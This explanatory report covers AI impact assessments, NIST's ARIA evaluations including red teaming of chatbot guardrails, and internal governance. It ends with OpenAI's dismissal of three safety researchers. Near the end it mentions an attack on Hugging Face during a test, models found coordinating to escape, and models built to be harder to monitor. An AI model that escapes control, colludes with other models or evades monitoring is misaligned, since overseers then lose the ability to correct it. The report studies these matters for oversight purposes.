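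Suppose a department invents a system to sort applications for flood-repair grants. A model marks simple claims for quick approval and sends the rest to an officer, which can delay payment by months. The form asks, among other things, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they could last, who collected the training data and whether a non-automated process is available if the system fails. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording. Imagine that the department's answers earn these points:

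| Risk area | Grant system | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 31 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Total | 92 | 169 |

A score of 92 is 54.4 per cent of the maximum, which puts the grant system at Level III. The department then answers the mitigation questions. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points available, which means 62 points or more, it may deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. The deduction lowers the score to 78.2, or 46.3 per cent of the maximum, and moves the system down to Level II. Without the deduction, the system stays at Level III.

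The level determines which safeguards the department must put in place. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review, and the requirements for review and human involvement become stricter as the level rises. One mitigation point can therefore reduce the obligations of the department running the grant system, even though the risk to a flooded household has hardly changed.

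Another weakness of the deduction is that it applies to the whole score, whichever risks the mitigation addresses. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn none of them and still qualify by scoring well on privacy, data quality and procedural fairness. The rule's simplicity has some value, since it gives officials a clear reason to plan safeguards early and lets outsiders check the arithmetic. But qualifying does not show that the safeguards reduce the particular harms that raised the score.

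Missing knowledge can also lower the score, because the instructions tell officials who do not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. If the grant department could not answer questions that would have added 8 points, its risk score would be 84, or 49.7 per cent, and the system would be rated Level II without any mitigation. However, officials can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the people the system serves, or contain biases, and must explain why.

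A small difference in points can matter in real assessments too. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work recorded a score of 30. On the scale Canada then used, which had a maximum of 126, that was about 24 per cent, which put the system at Level I, three points short of Level II. The requirements listed for Level I did not include peer review.

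### The European duty and the international standard

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty will fall mainly on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. It also covers companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set terms for life and health insurance. A private supermarket that uses software to sort job applications would not be covered because it provides no public service, even though the Act classes such software as high-risk.

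The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups the system is likely to affect. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, using information from the provider. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain. The deployer reports the results to the national authority that supervises the market, and it updates the assessment when the facts change.

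Unlike the Canadian form, Article 27 has no score or levels. It also sets no threshold of harm at which a deployer must give up the system. This leaves room for judgement about rights that are hard to quantify, but it also allows a deployer to complete the assessment, find a serious risk and decide that its planned measures are good enough. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, may still forbid the use.

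ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on when and how to carry out an impact assessment of an AI system and how to document it. It covers effects on individuals and society, and an organisation can use it alongside its ordinary risk management. Because the standard is guidance, the organisation decides which effects are acceptable.

### The quality of the answers

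In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations, including the Canadian questionnaire. Thirteen set out a procedure, and all thirteen relied on questionnaires or checklists. The researchers concluded that current frameworks depend mainly on assessors' subjective answers, which can be biased by their beliefs and experience. They called for more objective tools.

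Five of the 16 frameworks gave clear information about mitigation, seven mentioned measures without specifying them, and four left mitigation out. Only two covered the risks that remain after mitigation or that a mitigation creates, and both did so briefly. In the sepsis example, lowering the threshold would catch more patients but also produce more false alerts, which nurses might learn to ignore. An assessor who didn't consider new risks would record only the benefit. Xia and colleagues studied the frameworks' documents, so their findings concern the content of the forms, and a team's actual assessment could be better or worse depending on how careful the team is.

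Studies of completed assessments suggest that they often omit important detail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and evaluates employee reviews. The assessment barely discussed why the system might produce undesirable effects, and the form required only the general type of training data. A reader could learn that the tool might affect people but not how, which an engineer would need to know to fix the tool.

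*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the assessment of the system Canada uses to sort visitor visa applications. By its count, only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long explanation, so the completed document gave limited detail about how the system worked in practice, the constraints on the institution and the people affected. Each study chose a single case, so neither can show how thorough Canadian assessments are in general.

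Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A group of lawyers, technical staff, managers and others uses it to examine an algorithm's purpose, data, workings and effect on fundamental rights. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots in Dutch public bodies. The pilots had outside moderators and a standard time of five hours.

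Participants who had doubted the value of the exercise had a better opinion of it afterwards. Some appreciated the different perspectives, and some gained unexpected insights from the discussions. But several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question adequately, and the form gave no guidance. The moderators sometimes had time for only an abstract discussion of data quality or the algorithm's performance. They also warned that organisations might treat the form as a "checkbox" and write whatever it seemed to require.

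The pilots were voluntary and the organisers had trouble finding enough participants, so those who took part were probably among the more willing organisations. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the feedback too favourable, and that organisations were less likely to bring a highly controversial algorithm. Even these participants needed help to answer the questions well. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat has faced a similar problem and has written a guide to make answers to its questionnaire more consistent.

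### Whether assessments change or stop projects

Straatman and colleagues give some evidence that an assessment can interrupt a project. In some of the pilots, discussion revealed ethical problems serious enough that the participants had to take the case back to the people responsible for it. These problems did not infringe any fundamental right, so they emerged because the discussion went beyond the questions on the form. The report does not describe any organisation then cancelling its project, but it could hardly have measured this, since the university did not normally see the completed forms and the pilots ended soon after the sessions.

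Timing probably limited the effect as well. Almost all the participating organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or put into use. By then a department has spent money and made promises, and it is easier to add a safeguard than to ask whether it needs the algorithm at all. But one outside developer in the pilots pointed out that, in the preliminary phase, many issues are not clear enough to answer the assessment's questions properly. The Canadian rules deal with this by requiring two assessments, one at the start of the design phase and another before the system goes into production.

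Older kinds of impact assessment have the same problem. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on environmental, health and other assessments, found several studies criticising assessments that arrived after the key policy decisions. Some health assessments never reached the decision-makers because they were not finished in time.

Researchers can also study cancelled systems to learn what stopped them. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 31 were already in use, nine ended after a pilot and only three ended during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition.

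The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision. Government doubts about effectiveness played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Impact assessment was not among the categories. Accounts of individual cases show a similar pattern. In Arkansas, a new algorithm drastically cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received. One of them, who could not get an explanation for the cut, wrote in to ask the state to switch the algorithm off. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) gives the case as an example of how resistance from affected people can lead to a system being abandoned.

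These cases don't show that assessments never stop projects. Redden and colleagues found the cases through experts, news reports and public documents, mostly during 2020, when few governments required an assessment. If officials had quietly dropped a project after an assessment, newspapers would rarely have reported it. The findings do suggest that pressure from courts, journalists and the public often stopped systems already in use that an earlier assessment should have stopped.

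Researchers have been asking for better evidence that AI risk assessment works. In 2023, Xia and colleagues noted that it was unclear how effectively existing frameworks assessed and reduced the risks of AI. Three years later, Irigoyen and colleagues found that AI risk assessment methods still had not been thoroughly tested across different kinds of organisation. When Canada consulted on changes to its rules, participants asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to improve the quality of assessments and examine whether existing requirements were effective.

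Canada could answer part of that question from its own files. Departments complete the questionnaire when they design a system and again after they build it. Comparing the two versions would show which risks officials found, which safeguards they added and whether the system's purpose changed. But departments only have to publish the final version. They don't have to disclose projects that end between the two assessments, which are the ones most likely to show that an assessment stopped a project.

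## Testing models, applications and real use

An impact assessment lists the problems that assessors expect. Testing can show whether those problems occur and how often. Testers can send questions to a model, watch people use the finished product, or study a whole town after thousands of its residents have used it. These approaches can give quite different results for the same AI system.

### Three layers of evaluation

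*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety testing into three layers. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, such as its output, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the environment. The paper is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, but it suggests the layers might also suit other kinds of AI.

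The researchers used misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. Whether a wrong answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it, what they want it for and whether the product labels AI-made content clearly, so testers have to study users. Damage to public trust in the news also depends on factors outside the product, such as whether a country has respected fact-checkers.

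The supermarket that sorts job applications by score could test at each layer too.

| Layer | Test at the supermarket | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in an employment gap | Whether recruiters follow the scores |
| Human interaction | Watch recruiters work through the ranked list | What happens to rejected applicants across the town |
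| Systemic impact | Compare how long people with and without gaps stay out of work where most employers use the software | Which part of which employer's system caused the difference |

Developers can run capability tests before release, repeat them easily and use the results to improve the model. But a model's good score can mislead if the test questions were in its training data, a problem known as data contamination. Tests with users take longer, and some effects, such as growing reliance on a chatbot's advice, may appear only after months of use.

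Systemic effects are the hardest to measure. An effect may be too small to notice in any one conversation but large across a population, where many other things are changing at the same time. Some direct effects become known only after release. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts or evidence from comparable technologies until then.

Another option is to measure how well a society could cope. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating countries on their vulnerability to an AI-related shock, their ability to respond to one and their longer-term preparations. For a biological attack, the indicators might include population health, stocks of medicines and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A trial using public data on Australia identified some weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles. But without an agreed standard of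 resilience, the researchers could not tell whether Australia's was adequate.

Testers can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence, and some methods test more than one layer. For example, when people try to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, they learn both what the model can produce and how hard it would be for a malicious user to get it.

### Where published evaluations cluster

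Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and 75 per cent tested text output. Only four tested audio, and none tested video.

Even the evaluations of well-studied harms had gaps. The collection included 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, but 60 covered only text. About one in six dealt with stereotypes linking men and women to certain occupations, while traits such as age, religion and disability received much less attention.

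The survey relied on what its authors and reviewers knew, so it may have missed work from other fields. Its figures for audio and video are probably out of date. Gandhi and colleagues still cited it in 2025 when they described broader evaluations as rare.

### How NIST ran its pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to test the same products in several ways. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on language models.

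Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain the reasons for the pilot in the programme's design document, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. They share the system-safety view that good performance does not prove a system safe. Evaluators need to know what a system outputs, as well as whether anyone sees the output, how they interpret it, what they do next and what happens as a result.

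NIST used three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, with plot twists standing in for private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet and other preferences, with unsuitable recipes standing in for failures of personalisation such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information, with invented landmarks standing in for confident false statements.

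Each scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the application could and could not tell the user. Withholding permitted information also broke the rule, so an application could not pass the TV Spoilers scenario by refusing to discuss television.

NIST then tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, usually one engineer ran a fixed script of prompts. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts about one Fourth of July barbecue, which had to suit a vegetarian, then cost under $50, then avoid nuts, then be safe for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rule, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire.

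These levels differ from Weidinger and colleagues' layers. In their terms, the fixed prompts and much of the red teaming test capability, while field testing examines human interaction. The pilot did not measure systemic impact.

### Who does the red teaming

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pilot recruited its red team. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, ran the exercise online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in the NIST scenarios.

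Open recruitment responded to two criticisms of red teaming inside companies. A developer's own testers may be too alike, and they may look for harms their employer has already listed and miss those that users would name. Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's government on an exercise covering nine countries and languages, to look for cultural bias that an English-speaking team could easily miss. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises produce useful results and that most countries developing AI could run them. Several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, so their conclusion is partly the organisers' view of their own work.

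Even a large and varied red team needs to know what it is looking for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, which has raised concern that some of this testing is more for show than for reducing risk. Red teamers also deliberately try to make a system fail, so their success rate does not indicate how often ordinary users will encounter the same failure.

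### From answers to scores

Seven annotators read the conversations and answered set questions about them, such as whether the application had broken its guardrail and whether its information was up to date. The red teamers and field testers gave their opinions in questionnaires. NIST converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined them into the Contextual Robustness Index.

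*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST calculates its scores. For each level of testing, NIST combines the answers to each question, then combines the results across questions to get one score from the annotators and another from the users. It averages these two to get the score for that level. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

In red teaming, for example, annotators gave Pathfinder 3.52 and users gave it 2.24:

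(3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

In field testing, the annotators' score of 3.06 and the users' score of 1.67 average 2.365, which appears in the results as 2.36. The fixed prompts involved no users, so the score for that test is the annotators' 0.72. Pathfinder's overall score is 2.88, the highest of 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36.

The tables that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report give these scores for one application in each scenario:

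| Test | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst in a different test: Pathfinder in red teaming, TV Spoilers in field testing and Meal Planner on the fixed prompts. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. The table can therefore show only how one application's results varied between tests, not whether Meal Planner is riskier than Pathfinder.

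Using the highest score prevents two good results from hiding a bad one. If NIST had averaged the three levels, Meal Planner would have scored 4.16 instead of 6.30. But the highest of several uncertain scores is the one most likely to be too high by chance, especially when the samples are small. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that Meal Planner's high scores came from small samples.

### Why the tests gave different results

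Much of the apparent risk in the field-testing score for TV Spoilers came from testers' disappointment with the answers rather than from plots given away in ordinary use. The typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which counted as a risk of 0. But testers gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, and each of these counted as 5.

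The method of averaging also affected which result was worst. For field testers' opinions, NIST used the median, the middle value when the scores are put in order. The five question scores for TV Spoilers were 0, 1.67, 5, 5 and 5, so the median was 5. Using the mean, 3.33, would have reduced the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would have been the worst result instead of field testing.

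Another difficulty is that the levels used different questions. Annotators judged the red-team and field conversations on some extra points, such as whether the answers contained superfluous information. They answered only five questions at all three levels. Averaging the published scores for those five gives a fairer comparison:

| Test | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
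| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Red teaming now gives the worst results for Pathfinder and TV Spoilers. The fixed prompts still give the worst results for Meal Planner, by a wide margin. The choice of questions and averages therefore explains the order for TV Spoilers, but it doesn't explain the large gaps between the fixed prompts and field testing for Pathfinder and Meal Planner.

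Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the Meal Planner result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The annotators' scores count against the first explanation, because the annotators also rated the field conversations as much less risky than the scripted ones on the same five questions. The script may be part of the problem, because several of its prompts are worded as replies, such as "Actually, this is what I meant", and would be unclear if an application received them without the earlier messages.

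Results for Pathfinder and Meal Planner suggest that benchmarks can either understate or overstate an AI system's risk in use. Pathfinder's risk score on the same five questions was about three times as high in field testing as on the fixed prompts. Meal Planner's risk score was less than half as high in field testing as on the fixed prompts. If both results are sound, a buyer cannot correct a benchmark score by assuming that real use will be somewhat worse, and would have to test the product with its own users.

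### How much weight the pilot can bear

The three sets of scores are based on 196 annotated sessions, with opinions from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The scores have no margins of error, so it is unclear whether a half-point difference is more than chance. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the scores to describe each application's weaknesses and do not rank the models.

The annotators also found some judgements difficult. They annotated 508 dialogues across the whole pilot, and four annotators made 964 assessments of risk. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times when asked whether the application had broken its guardrail, and in 111 cases they could not tell. They did not reach the question in the other 223 because of an earlier answer. *ARIA Annotation*, a set of NIST training slides, includes a step in which annotators receive feedback and calibrate their judgements. NIST's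 table of calibrated verdicts has 49 yes and 218 no.

Among clear verdicts, the share of violations fell from 29 per cent before calibration to 18 per cent after it. The second table has far fewer verdicts, so part of the fall may come from a different mix of conversations. The totals also do not show how often two annotators disagreed about the same conversation. Still, such a large fall suggests that the estimated rate of violations depends heavily on how annotators apply the rule.

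The pilot collected very little data on some questions. Only 65 of its 1,582 annotations dealt with the content of the answers, including superfluous information. In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information, and in red teaming they all scored 4.69. Applications with different purposes would be unlikely to score so similarly, so the scores probably reflect the method more than the applications.

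The low stakes of TV Spoilers allowed NIST to invite the public to attack the systems without teaching anyone how to do harm, but they also limit what the test can show about serious risks. A developer may have trained a model thoroughly to withhold instructions for making a weapon but hardly at all to withhold the ending of a television series. Failure in TV Spoilers would then be weak evidence that the model would reveal the weapon instructions. Attackers may also try harder to get those instructions than to get spoilers.

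Field testing also did not measure actual harm. The questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but a person with a nut allergy is harmed only by eating it. NIST could observe the unsafe recipe and the user's trust in it, which is more than a capability test provides. To learn whether anyone was harmed, it would have had to track what people ate afterward.

### From the pilot to a method others can use

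NIST published its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* on 18 September 2026. The manual sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation so that other organisations can plan their own. A month earlier, NIST had released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations follow the framework's four stages to design an assessment around their own aims, and can apply it to agents as well as chatbots.

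NIST also continues to test models in isolation. Defense One (2026) describes AITE, a platform where developers submit models and NIST scores them using common data and metrics. The first evaluations are planned for August 2026. Organisations supplying the data must use original datasets that are not publicly accessible, which reduces the risk that a model has been trained on the test questions. The evaluations still do not show how people will use a model's output.

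None of this gives an organisation a pass mark. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the responsible NIST division, says that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. According to the same article, the evaluation plan makes clear that ARIA does not certify products. Schwartz and colleagues also state that NIST does not set thresholds for its measurements. A company that receives a score of 4.29 has to decide for itself whether to release, change or abandon the product.

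## Ethics frameworks and governance inside organisations

Someone inside a company has to decide whether to release a product, because a test score alone isn't enough to settle the question. Many organisations publish an ethics framework, a set of principles such as fairness, safety and transparency, to guide these decisions. Their internal governance determines who applies the principles and who can act when a system violates them.

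### From a principle to a decision

Suppose the supermarket that scores job applications adopts the principle "we treat applicants fairly". Hardly anyone would disagree with it, but a programmer or a recruiter couldn't work out from it what to do. Staff first have to turn it into a requirement that the software could fail to meet.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 20 of the 50 capable people with an employment gap score below 60. If 40 of the 400 capable people without a gap also do, the shares are 40 and 10 per cent. The software would then fail a rule that the two shares may differ by at most 5 percentage points. It would pass a rule that capable people scoring below 60 may make up at most 10 per cent of all applicants, because they make up 6 per cent. Either rule could count as a definition of fairness, and a team that wants to keep the software has a reason to choose the second.

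The next step is a checklist or a document that records whether the system meets the requirement. One item on a checklist might be whether anyone has compared scores for people with and without gaps. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups and its known limits. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset, such as who collected it, how, and which people it leaves out. At the supermarket, a datasheet would show that the model learned from recruiters' past decisions, and a model card could report the 40 and 10 per cent. But the provider writes the model card, so even an excellent one could omit the other half of the hazard, which is the supermarket's rule that recruiters need not open applications scoring below 60.

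A reviewer then compares the documents with the requirement and recommends what to do. Finally, a named person decides whether to release the system, change it or stop it. The recruiter who reads individual applications can correct a wrong score but can't withdraw the software, so the supermarket needs someone more senior to make this decision.

An ethics framework can fail at several points. Staff may never write the requirements it calls for, or may mark them as met without running the tests. The reviewer may see the results only after the company has signed a contract. The person who receives the reviewer's recommendation may lack the power to stop the release, or may have a bonus that depends on the release going ahead.

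### An experiment with an ethics code

Ethics codes are the simplest part of this chain to test, because researchers can show a code to some people and not to others. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) this way. The ACM, a professional body for computing, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

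The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told the first group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and told the second, made up of 29 students and 49 professionals, that the backbone was the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

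All participants then read 11 short dilemmas about matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based most of the dilemmas on questions that programmers had posted online. They preferred dilemmas on which people in a trial run had disagreed, because a code of ethics can hardly change an answer that everyone finds obvious.

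In one study, seeing a code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to responses on any of 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software made cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

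The study is too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points on a single dilemma could easily arise by chance. On the dilemma about a developer's responsibility to report a problem, 71 per cent of professionals with the code and 59 per cent of those without it chose the same option, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement about ethics.

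Earlier research on codes of ethics had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was in place, and two that found no significant effect. They also describe work by Harrington on employees who misused computers, in which codes had little effect and people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. This gives some support to making a particular person answerable for a system, although Harrington's work concerned misconduct such as sabotage and fraud, not software design.

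The students' answers to the Dieselgate dilemma suggest another approach. When the researchers later asked whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal. None of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide differently when they can connect a choice with a known case and its consequences. But the comparison was not randomised, and students who followed the news may have differed in other ways.

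An ethics code also has to work on people with deadlines and managers, and the participants in the experiment had neither. Engineers at Volkswagen recognised the problem with the software without being prompted and objected to management, but they did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the company went ahead anyway. A checklist or model card might work better than a code because it asks for a specific fact at a specific time. It might equally leave the decision unchanged and only document it more neatly. The experiment didn't test checklists or model cards, so it can't show which outcome is more common.

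### Risk owners, reviewers and boards

Internal governance is supposed to supply the authority that a written ethics framework lacks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires management to assign responsibilities, but organisations divide the work in different ways. The supermarket might use the following roles.

| Role | Duty at the supermarket | Likely weakness |
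|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The head of recruitment answers for harm to applicants and can suspend the software | The same person may be under pressure to fill jobs quickly |
| Independent reviewer | A specialist outside the project checks the test results against the requirement | The project team controls what the reviewer sees |
| Ethics board | Lawyers, technical staff and outsiders discuss difficult cases | The board may only give advice |
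| Internal audit | Employees who report to the directors check whether others did their work | They may check that a document exists without judging its quality |
| Channel for dissent | A recruiter can report a problem without going through a manager | Staff may expect punishment |

Separating builders from reviewers matters because people who have spent a year on a project want it to succeed. But the builders know the system best, and a reviewer who depends entirely on their account adds little. Internal auditors have a related difficulty, because they know the organisation better than outside auditors do but work for the company whose conduct they examine.

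An ethics board's influence depends on its powers and on when it becomes involved. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group whose role was to review reports on models' capabilities and make recommendations before deployment, according to a company description quoted in a 2024 letter to its chief executive from Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress. When a group only makes recommendations, somebody else still makes the decision. A review just before deployment would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

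Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, lists some of the decisions OpenAI's employees had to make around that attack: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume training and testing. An organisation that wants to control such risks needs someone with authority over each of these decisions as well as over release.

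### New York City's voluntary reviews

New York City had principles and committees for AI before it had binding rules on its use. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, first audited how the city governed its use of AI in 2023. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies, including the police, schools, child welfare and buildings departments. It found their approaches "incomplete and ad hoc". Agencies had to report some kinds of AI each year but had no rules on how to use AI.

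DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. It found that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, which were to adopt a single framework for AI, find the gaps in existing policy and put effective governance in place, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April the city had developed definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started a process for assessing risk.

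According to Smart Cities Dive, the office had not completed its requirements for approving AI tools, its data quality procedures, its monitoring of accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use. These affect actual decisions more directly than the work it had finished. Without approval requirements, reviewers have no definite standard to judge a tool against, so an agency can't fail the review.

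Agencies could also avoid review altogether. The auditors found that risk assessments were done on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city still had no complete inventory of those tools and no formal process for hearing the public's concerns about AI. Voluntary review may miss the tools that need it most, because an agency with a doubtful tool can decline an assessment that a more careful agency would volunteer for.

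A spokesperson for the technology office told City & State that the office's latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have been using more tools, reporting them more honestly, or both. The total doesn't show how many of the tools had been assessed.

Progress was also slower than officials had expected. In its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025), published in October, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation expected to release new or updated policy documents and training materials "imminently". Six months later, the auditors still found the gaps described above. The City Council has meanwhile passed laws that require a separate Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints. The city was due to create the office by June 2026. City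 Hall later said that the budget included six posts for the office, but had announced nothing more about its work.

In a separate audit, the city's own comptroller examined the technology office itself, which also ran MyCity, a website with an AI chatbot that was intended to bring city services together. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that MyCity was poorly managed and that its chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. According to a summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025), spending on the programme exceeded $100 million, and controls on oversight and testing were weak. The technology office disagreed with every recommendation and chose to make no changes.

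One office was therefore responsible both for guiding other agencies' use of AI and for a faulty AI product of its own. The auditors could expose the fault but not make the office fix it. A separate accountability office may help with this conflict of interest, provided it can require agencies to act on its findings.

### Why organisations complete the form and keep the risk

New York's agencies could skip a voluntary assessment. When an assessment is compulsory, an organisation that expects a result it won't like can resort to symbolic compliance, which means following the procedure without reducing the risk.

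This need not involve dishonesty. Directors, customers and regulators can see a policy or a completed checklist, but they can rarely see a harm that didn't happen. Writing the document takes a few days, while retraining a model may take months and delay a launch. The staff who fill in the form often belong to the team whose project it could stop. They may also write vaguely because they fear that a frank description of a serious risk will later help someone sue the company. If managers then reward teams for finishing forms, the organisation can learn very little even when everyone does their job well.

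IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports on a state audit of AI use at ten agencies in New South Wales, Australia. All ten kept a register of AI, but only four recorded in it which systems they had formally assessed. Checking only whether each agency had a register would have missed this gap. Some of the other six may keep their assessments elsewhere, so the finding doesn't prove that they neglected the risks, but a manager could not use their registers to find the systems that still needed a review.

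Ethics codes can also help organisations appear ethical. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work by Wood and Rimmer, who thought this was why codes had become popular but also considered them a useful start. A record of review decisions is better evidence of compliance than a code. If a company has reviewed 40 systems and never delayed, changed or rejected one, either its teams are unusually careful or its reviewers have little influence. Outsiders would need to see some of the reviews to know which.

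### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

When formal review fails, an organisation depends on employees who are willing to object. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the three former employees disagree about why.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement about the three researchers it dismissed: "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not describe the violations more specifically.

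In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He later wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

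Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked for this access to be removed but the IT department failed to act, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about new kinds of model that would be harder to monitor.

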